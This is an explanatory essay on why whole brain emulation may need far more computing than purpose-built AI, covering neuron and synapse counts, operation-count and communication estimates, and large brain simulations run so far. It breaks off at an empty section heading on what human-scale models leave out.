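# Why brain emulation needs more computing than purpose-built AI, and how far human-derived minds can scale

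## What is being compared

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to run a particular person's brain as a computer program. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and build a software model from the scan, which should behave much as the original did. Companies that build artificial intelligence today instead design a system for digital hardware and train it until it performs well, without copying anyone's brain. Either method could in principle produce a machine that thinks as well as a person, but one long-standing view is that emulation would need far more computing power. Writers also disagree about how far an emulated mind could be extended. It could run faster, exist in many copies or receive extra neurons, but at some point such changes might leave it with a structure that is no longer human.

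### The brain in figures

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons. When its combined input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. Neurons connect at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call lasting change of this kind plasticity and generally consider it the physical basis of learning. A working model of a brain therefore has to compute spikes from moment to moment and update the synapses they change.

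The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, puts about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that supports perception, language and planning. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the head and takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The rest of the brain has fewer than 1 billion.

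In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain to a study of four male brains. He calculated that a sample this small only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Counts of neurons in the cortex also vary. The 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had twice as many as others.

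The usual round figure of 100 trillion synapses is probably low. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the most precise count they cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone. In human recordings, cortical neurons fire slowly, often averaging 0.5 to 4 times a second, with bursts of activity during tasks. The textbook figure for the brain's power use is about 20 watts.

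### Emulation, simulation and designed AI

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run programs written for an old one. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulated people, described brain emulation to Horgan as porting the software in a human brain to new hardware.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first detailed roadmap for the technology, separated emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. They also gave the distinction a formal version. Take a system S whose state x changes in steps by a rule f, under an input I, and whose output O depends on the state through a function g:

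x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has a state X, a rule F and an output function G. T simulates S if it starts from nearly the same state, takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if it also has the same rule, so that F equals f once each state of one system is matched with a state of the other.

A brain could not pass this test strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have little in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise a living brain tolerates. The emulation then does something the original might have done. This standard limits the precision an emulation needs, and therefore the computing.

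Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a program trained to predict text, that has learned from one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so a model can reproduce the text without reproducing the brain processes behind it.

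Outside the definitions, people use "brain simulation" more loosely. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, said in a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, that language models are in a sense "brain simulators" because they replicate some human behaviour. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the survey's authors, excludes them because their architecture differs from the brain's. Neuroscientists use "brain simulation" for almost any large model made of neurons. The disagreement is only about wording, but a reader unaware of it can easily take a "simulation of the human brain" to be much more than it is.

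It is harder to decide which properties of a brain an emulation has to keep. An emulator of an old computer reproduces its processor, memory and stored bits without modelling the electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that one could emulate the circuits too, but that this would be inefficient and add little of interest. Sometimes the emulator can even skip steps by having the new machine's processor directly calculate a result the old program needs. But an analogue video effect may depend so closely on the electronics that reproducing it requires a detailed model of them.

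Nobody yet knows which case applies to brains. A modeller can treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, track the ion channels (the pores in the membrane that produce the spike), or simulate individual molecules. A model's level of detail is the finest process it computes explicitly, and the amount of computing an emulation needs depends heavily on it.

One of emulation's main attractions is that it may not require builders to understand the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which those parts change one another, would be enough. But a builder who does not know what a patch of cortex is for cannot safely replace it with something that does the same job with less computing, so the emulation has to keep detail that may be unnecessary.

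Designed AI means any system whose algorithms people built or trained for digital hardware and did not copy from a particular brain. This includes today's language models, even though the units in their artificial neural networks were originally loosely modeled on neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a borderline case, a network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films. It matches the activity of real cells without using a map of their wiring, so by the definitions above it simulates a piece of brain but does not emulate it.

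### Four meanings of "efficient"

People who say that one kind of mind is more efficient than another may be talking about quite different costs.

Most estimates count arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith judged it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain at its tasks, but cautioned readers against putting much weight on the numbers. Estimates like his allow any algorithm that matches the brain's performance, whereas an emulation must also simulate the biology that produces it.

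A program that needs little arithmetic can still be hard to run if it has to store and move a lot of data. For an emulation of a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, depending on the neuron model. For some 70 million neurons, that comes to around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One current graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, can do the arithmetic fast enough, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. The model would need four to seven GPUs to hold it, and they would have to exchange spikes continually. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized models more than processing power does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* similarly suggests that the living brain's bottleneck is likely to be communication between its parts. Communication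 is also easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most of the long-distance traffic and their information content is fairly easy to quantify.

The brain compares best with computers on energy use. It uses a total of 20 watts for storage, computation and communication, and the Allen Institute suggests that engineers could use the brain as a guide to AI systems that consume less power.

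The remaining quantity to compare is experience, meaning how many examples a system needs before it can do something. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. An emulation would start with an unusual advantage, because it would already know whatever the scanned person had learned over years of ordinary life. Designed AI needs computing for its training, but a single training run can serve every copy that runs afterwards.

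A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When people call the brain efficient, they usually mean in its use of energy or in how it learns, and neither determines how much arithmetic an emulation needs.

The comparison assumes that the brain emulation and the purpose-built AI run on the same hardware, because the brain's low power use depends on living tissue, where a synapse stores its strength and acts on it in the same place. A digital machine running a model of that tissue has to fetch each stored strength from memory, do the sum and write the result back, so it reproduces the brain's organisation without its energy efficiency. The question is therefore how much computing each program needs on the same digital machine.

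That framing can hide a bias, because chip designers have shaped present-day processors around the large, regular blocks of arithmetic that designed AI uses. These processors handle a brain's sparse, irregular spikes poorly, so any gap measured on today's GPUs partly reflects how GPUs are designed. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects emulations to run on digital hardware specialised for the purpose. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains already operate close to the physical limits of computing, economically efficient AI will have to become brain-like as well. That change in AI would narrow the gap over time, through new designs, but it would not make a neuron-by-neuron model run any faster on existing machines.

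### The three claims

One claim is that emulation needs far more computing than designed AI to do the same work. An early version appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). Hans Moravec, a roboticist, supposed that 100 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second) could do the job of a brain, which he took to have 100 billion neurons. That leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of neurons do together.

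Zanichelli and colleagues allow 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is 300 to 4,000 times Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second. The comparison is crude because an instruction is not a FLOP, the larger figure is for mouse neurons, and Moravec was guessing how much computing would be needed by programs nobody had written. But it indicates the size of the gap people have in mind when they call emulation inefficient.

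Hanson doubts that such a gap would decide which kind of mind gets the work. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he points out that artificial software has an advantage over people today because computers keep improving and brains do not. Emulations would end that advantage by running on the same computers. He also thinks brain software is so well integrated that artificial software would need very large investments to match it at what brains do best, and he expects emulations to stay competitive in many jobs for a long time. His view concerns the quality of the software, so it could be right even if each emulated hour took more computing.

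A separate claim is that adding neurons to a brain of human design soon stops helping. Speeding up or copying a mind doesn't change its design, but new neurons have to be integrated with the existing ones. The best-known source of this worry is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that the brain's parts evolved to work with one another at their present sizes. Specifically, he warned that an enlarged brain might break down. It could also stay healthy but gain less and less from each addition, and evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for the other.

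The last claim is about the structure of an uplifted mind, one that began as human and now stands well above unaided human ability. A mind's cognitive architecture is its lasting organisation: its parts, how they connect, and how they represent, remember and learn. Yudkowsky holds that a person could not become a hundred times as intelligent without a whole new architecture. Hanson assumes that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized" beyond a few tweaks, and pictures a world of recognisably human minds in which a "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed. The claim about structure does not simply follow from the claim about size. Even if adding neurons stopped helping, a mind could still be sped up or copied, so someone who thinks that an uplifted mind must become non-human has to show that these methods also stop helping.

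Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody can test the three claims by timing an emulated person against a language model. According to the Asimov Press essay, a viable emulation would need a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No model of any animal has all of these, and the largest simulations, which have as many neurons as a human brain, rely on guesses about how those neurons connect. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its approximately 16,000 identified cells. The Allen Institute estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Until then, all the evidence on the three claims is indirect and comes from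 calculations, partial models, existing AI systems, and the brains of people and other animals.

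## Estimates made by counting operations

Most estimates of what an emulation would cost start from a list of parts. A modeller counts the neurons and synapses, decides how much arithmetic each one needs, and multiplies. The number of operations for each second of brain time is then

C = (N × a) + (S × r × b)

Here N is the number of neurons and a is the arithmetic each neuron needs per second. S is the number of synapses, r is how many spikes reach an average synapse each second, and b is the arithmetic needed for each arriving spike. Published values of N agree to within a factor of two, and those of S to within a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from a and b, which depend on how much biology the modeller includes.

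### What one neuron costs

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is among the cheapest models that still produce spikes. It stores one changing number, the membrane voltage u, and at every time step the program replaces it with

u + (Δt/τ) × (u_rest − u + R × I)

where Δt is the length of the step, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, u_rest the voltage at rest, and τ a constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. If the new value passes the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. A program that computes Δt/τ once in advance needs five arithmetic operations per step, plus a comparison.

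Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, estimated that simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 FLOP per millisecond of brain time. *Evolving spiking neural networks* gives about seven FLOP per time step, which is close to Izhikevich's figure only if a step lasts a millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it becomes 70 FLOP per millisecond. *The step size impact on the computational cost of spiking neuron* reports that cost follows a power law in the step length, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing the step length used. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond.

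The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, computes the ion channels explicitly. Besides the voltage, it tracks the gates that open and close the sodium and potassium channels. Each gate has its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage. Izhikevich counted 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for this model, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

Izhikevich had also designed a model with only two variables that needed less computation. By his count, it could reproduce 21 features of real firing patterns for 13 FLOP per millisecond, against 19 features for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might reduce the computing needed for emulation by a factor of about a hundred. That saving now looks doubtful. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long (2014) solved the equations with three numerical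 methods and worked out how short the time steps had to be for an accurate answer. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least computation, but Izhikevich's model and the Hodgkin-Huxley model needed comparable amounts. An emulation may not need solutions that accurate, since it only has to keep its errors below the brain's own noise, but nobody has shown how much accuracy it can give up.

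All these counts treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons have long branches, and voltage varies along them. Modellers therefore divide the cell into short compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, and each compartment needs roughly as much computation as a single-point neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a full model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a single-point model.

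The low-end total for the leaky integrate-and-fire model is 86 billion neurons × 4 FLOP per neuron per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds per second, or about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The same multiplication gives the other rows.

| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond, per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3.4 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^16 |
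| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 5,000 | 4.3 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1,000,000 | 8.6 × 10^19 |

The last row is about 250,000 times the lowest figure in the first.

### Adding the synapses

If there are 10^14 synapses, each receives one spike per second on average, and each spike takes 10 operations to process, the synapses add 10^15 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, they add 10^16 FLOP/s. For leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the synapses need about as much computing as the neurons or more, while for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons they add between 1% and 12% to the neurons' total.

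This calculation assumes that the average firing rate of neurons equals the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if the busiest neurons had unusually many or few connections. It also assumes that a spike has a simple effect on the receiving cell and that the synapse's strength stays fixed.

The most important assumption is that the program does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives, which programmers call event-driven simulation. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every time step, typically 10,000 times per second of brain time. Even at one operation per update, 10^14 synapses would then need 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times the event-driven figure. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that event-driven methods could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. They add that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to such methods because their voltages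 change continuously, and that in a large, busy network, managing the events can take enough computation to cancel the reduction.

The 2025 survey uses Skocik and Long's counting method for two reference cases. The first has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that produce a fixed pulse of current. The second has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. For a human brain, the second case would need a large cluster, but it is within reach of systems like xAI's Colossus. Zanichelli and colleagues put Colossus's theoretical peak at over 10^20 low-precision FLOP/s.

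Neither case includes long-term plasticity, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a brain model without any synaptic change to be severely confused and have permanent amnesia. A usable emulation would have to add learning rules at every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues found much less published work on how much computing synapse models need than on the needs of neuron models, even though synapses often account for most of the total.

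### The cost at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom extended the method to levels of detail ranging from groups of neurons down to single molecules. For each level, they estimated how many things the model must track, how much arithmetic each one takes, and how often the model must update it. They described the results as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
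|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolism | 10^16 compartments, 100 small molecules in each | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 1,000 proteins and other molecules per compartment | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
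| States of protein complexes | 10 states for each protein | 10,000 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Location of complexes | 100 states or places for each protein | 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Models of faster processes need shorter time steps. Some plasticity depends on the order of spikes to within 5 milliseconds, so a spiking model can take steps of about a millisecond. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that simulates them needs shorter steps.

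Some rows contain arithmetic errors. In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith noted that the spiking row looks inconsistent with the rest, since 10^15 connections, at 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second, come to 10^19, not 10^18. The electrophysiology row has a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom give a figure of 1,000 FLOP per millisecond per compartment, which comes to 10^21 FLOP per second for 10^15 compartments. Errors of a factor of ten matter little in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, but no single row should be read as a precise requirement.

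Moving from the spiking network model to the more detailed electrophysiology model multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000 but increases memory by only a quarter. The spiking model already stores several values for every synapse, and the electrophysiology model mostly does more computation on a similar amount of data. Models with still finer detail also need more memory.

Another reason the chemical rows may be too high is that they assign every molecule at least 10,000 updates a second, although much of a cell's chemistry is slow. Sandberg and Bostrom note that changes in gene activity take minutes to hours and could be simulated in longer time steps. Updating slow processes less often would take less arithmetic than the table implies, though how much less depends on how tightly the slow chemistry is tied to the fast.

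In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, attendees put the level of detail an emulation would need somewhere between the spiking network and metabolism, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of attendees influenced the answer. Estimates that start from molecules are even less settled. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^28 FLOP/s for a 2006 calculation based on microtubules, protein tubes inside cells that a few researchers think take part in computing, while Carlsmith lists 10^21 for the same calculation.

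### Estimates of what the brain's work requires

Functional estimates, such as Carlsmith's, leave the choice of algorithm open. Moravec based his on the retina because engineers had written programs for similar early steps in vision. He estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied that by 100,000 to cover the whole brain and got 10^14, the same as the 100 million MIPS in his 1998 book. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation from the retina and got 10^12 to 10^14.

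Other writers started from different tasks. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated 10^14 from a program that locates sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. Eric Drexler, an engineer, compared deep learning systems for images, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s should be enough. These results are close together, but they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain is about as easy to match, for its size, as the part already imitated. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight for this kind of reason. Nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, the retina differs from other brain tissue, and some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher figures.

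Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt at a functional estimate. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked for an amount of computing power sufficient to match the brain, though not necessarily the minimum. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an existing bridge. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

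Carlsmith's preferred method resembles the counting described above. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that gives his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Many older estimates use the same method with much higher firing rates. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second at each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. At one spike per second, he would have gotten 10^14. Carlsmith notes that these older estimates all depend on the same basic approach, so having many of them adds little support.

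He also used physics to set an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so the brain's 20 watts limits how many bits it can erase each second. One calculation he cites puts the limit at 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The true figure is probably far lower, because the brain uses much of its energy on processes that don't compute anything, such as carrying a spike along a fibre. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more than this limit, though he does not consider the method airtight.

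Overall, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates. All his figures assume that memory and bandwidth don't limit the computation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are the better guesses within Carlsmith's ranges, and takes 10^14 arriving spikes per second as an upper limit. He counts one operation per spike, partly because some of what happens in a neuron's branches may amount to a few simple logical steps. This gives 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound for a human-level AI once people know how to build one well.

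Byrnes calls it conservative because the function needs less arithmetic than the biology performs. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, but that would take orders of magnitude more work. Byrnes thinks copying neurons wastes effort in the same way, perhaps by a factor of 100, but he admits he gives no justification for that number.

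Emulating an old video game console takes far more computing when the emulation must be exact. The Super Nintendo, from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes describes emulators that ran its games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, while a perfectly faithful one strained a 3-gigahertz machine in 2011. Another program, which simulated every transistor of even older games, could not run Pong, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer available. Clock speeds measure computing work only crudely, but the difference is clear. The fast emulators also needed patches for particular games, which their programmers could write because they could see when a game had gone wrong. It would be much harder to know what a shortcut had damaged in an emulated brain.

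Byrnes makes a related argument about memory. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a large language model has, such as vocabulary and general facts, and that this knowledge would compress to 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives nearly the same total. That total is only a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

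In June 2024 Byrnes weakened the claim after a commenter pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes is now more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain has learned with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of many weak hypotheses, most of them false, before it can tell which to keep. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, objected that compressing memory that much would increase the computing needed to use it.

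The direction of the estimate has some independent support. In 1986, Thomas Landauer calculated from psychological experiments that people learn about 2 bits per waking second, or 1.5 × 10^9 bits in all. An emulation needs more storage than this because it copies the cortex synapse by synapse, including circuits that duplicate one another. Byrnes describes hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex that each learn to detect edges in their own part of the scene, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network requires 8,000 terabytes, 80,000 times Byrnes's revised limit.

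### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts measured the brain by how many signals its parts exchange. Its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a benchmark in which a supercomputer searches a huge random network and must follow every link. In a brain, each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in November 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside that range.

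AI Impacts presents this as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of neurons and spikes, because it leaves out signalling within cells. The benchmark is only roughly comparable to a brain, since a node in its test network has 32 links on average, while a neuron has thousands. However, the test network is random, and a brain with mostly local connections should be easier to search.

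The TEPS figure is not fully independent of the arithmetic estimates, because Carlsmith's preferred method also starts by multiplying synapses by firing rate. The two methods differ in how much arithmetic they assign to each signal. AI Impacts multiplied the TEPS figure by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in a few existing computers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is how much arithmetic a supercomputer with brain-like communication would have, but the brain's tasks could need much less.

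An emulation can need much more hardware for memory traffic than for arithmetic. Byrnes's example machine was a gaming computer whose graphics card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and reads 10^12 bytes per second from memory. At one operation per arriving spike, 10^14 spikes per second would need little more than one such card. But Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each connection, and if every spike requires reading one of these records, the memory traffic alone would need 800 cards. Byrnes avoids this problem because he describes an AI with only 10 gigabytes of knowledge rather than an emulation. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

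Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, says that estimates often overlook communication between machines, and prices networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. If every neuron fires once a second, the equipment costs about $32,000 when the system sends each spike across the network once, and $37 million when it sends a separate message to each of 10^14 synapses. A real design would fall somewhere between, depending on how well it keeps connected neurons on the same machine.

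### How large the gap is

The functional estimates centre on 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. An emulation with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and event-driven synapses needs about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 1 to 10 times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. It needs 10^17 with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons (about 100 times Carlsmith's figure) and nearly 10^20 with a thousand compartments per neuron (about 100,000 times). If it had to include metabolism, it would need 10 billion times Carlsmith's figure and would perform over 600 times as many operations as the Landauer calculation allows the brain itself. The theoretical case that emulation is inefficient rests mainly on this difference between the computing needed to match the brain's functions and the computing needed to simulate its biology.

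The core of the argument is weak at the level of simple spikes, because Carlsmith's figure is itself a count of spikes at synapses and so is bound to be close to the computing needs of a simple spiking model. The argument then rests on Byrnes's unsupported factor of 100 and on the biological machinery that a designed system could leave out. Byrnes thinks, for example, that the whole cerebellum exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals. If he is right, a digital mind would not need it, but an emulation would still have to run its 69 billion neurons.

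The large gap at finer levels of detail may overstate designed AI's advantage. If experiments showed that the branches of a neuron carry out complicated calculations that the mind depends on, the emulation would need many compartments, but Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike might also be too low, so both estimates could rise. The ratio stays large only if a designed system can get the same results with less arithmetic, or if the detail is unnecessary but the emulation's builders have to keep it because they cannot tell that it is.

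Counting cannot decide between these possibilities. Carlsmith found that experts differ in where they place the burden of proof. Some want evidence before adding detail to simple models that have worked reasonably well, while others want evidence before leaving out any of the cell's complexity. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom report that researchers have identified about 200 chemical species involved in changing a synapse's strength. Many of these may be redundant ways of carrying out a few basic functions. If so, a handful of variables per synapse could replace them, and the estimate would stay near the spiking row of the table. If the individual reactions matter, the estimate moves towards the metabolism row, which is ten million times higher.

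## Brain simulations that have been run

The time a real machine takes to run a brain model depends on memory access and communication as well as the number of operations. Several groups have run models large enough to measure this effect. They usually report speed as a slowdown factor, which is the number of seconds the machine takes to simulate one second of brain activity.

### The largest runs

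*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early runs. A simulator called C2 ran a rat-sized network of 58 million neurons, firing 7.2 times a second on average, 65 times slower than real time. Japan's K computer ran 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses 2,482 times slower than real time. The slowdown depends on the firing rate as well as the size of the network, because the simulator must process each spike at thousands of synapses.

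*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs. At an average firing rate of 7 spikes per second, it was 65 times slower than real time. C2's rat simulation had the same slowdown at nearly the same firing rate, but with 1,500 times fewer neurons and about 100 times fewer synapses. The Digital Brain had only about 560 synapses per neuron, and its total was less than half the lowest usual estimate for a human brain.

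Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion. They ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, reported that LineShine entered the world ranking in first place. Feng and colleagues give computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but not how much brain time the runs simulated, so the slowdown factor is unknown.

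The most detailed of the large runs simulated the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, with colleagues at the Allen Institute and elsewhere, ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The university announced the work in November 2025 (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The program divides neurons into many compartments and tracks the ion flows and membrane voltage in them, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time, according to Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

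This run provides a check on the operation counts. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 nodes and performed an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If that rate and the slowdown factor describe the same run, simulating one second of brain time took 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 26 million per neuron per millisecond. The usual count for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with 1,000 compartments is only 1 million per millisecond. With as many operations per neuron as the Fugaku model, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. Better software might remove some of those operations, but the run is no evidence that the counts overstate the computing needed for detailed simulation.

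Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told reporters that such simulations now look feasible even at the scale of a monkey brain. He also cautioned, according to GeekWire, that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

At the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, a group is preparing a network the size of the human cortex for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (one that performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s). In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a randomly connected network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. For larger networks, they ran only four of the processes that would be needed, each building its own share of the network. This measured memory use and building time but simulated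 no activity. From these measurements, they projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Futurism wrote that the team had shown the network could run on JUPITER, but the paper reports no simulation of that size.

The projection looks reasonable on memory, though it does not cover speed. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that JUPITER has 23,536 processors with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory each, or about 23 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. The Leonardo run had about 25 bytes per synapse.

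Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model, which covered a square millimetre of each of 32 areas of macaque cortex, most of them visual. Each second of simulated activity took about 15 seconds to compute.

| Model | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Single point | 15 |
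| Mouse cortex | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 32 |
| K computer network | 82,944 nodes | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Single point | 2,482 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 65 |
| CerebroSim | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | Not reported |

### What the human-scale models leave out

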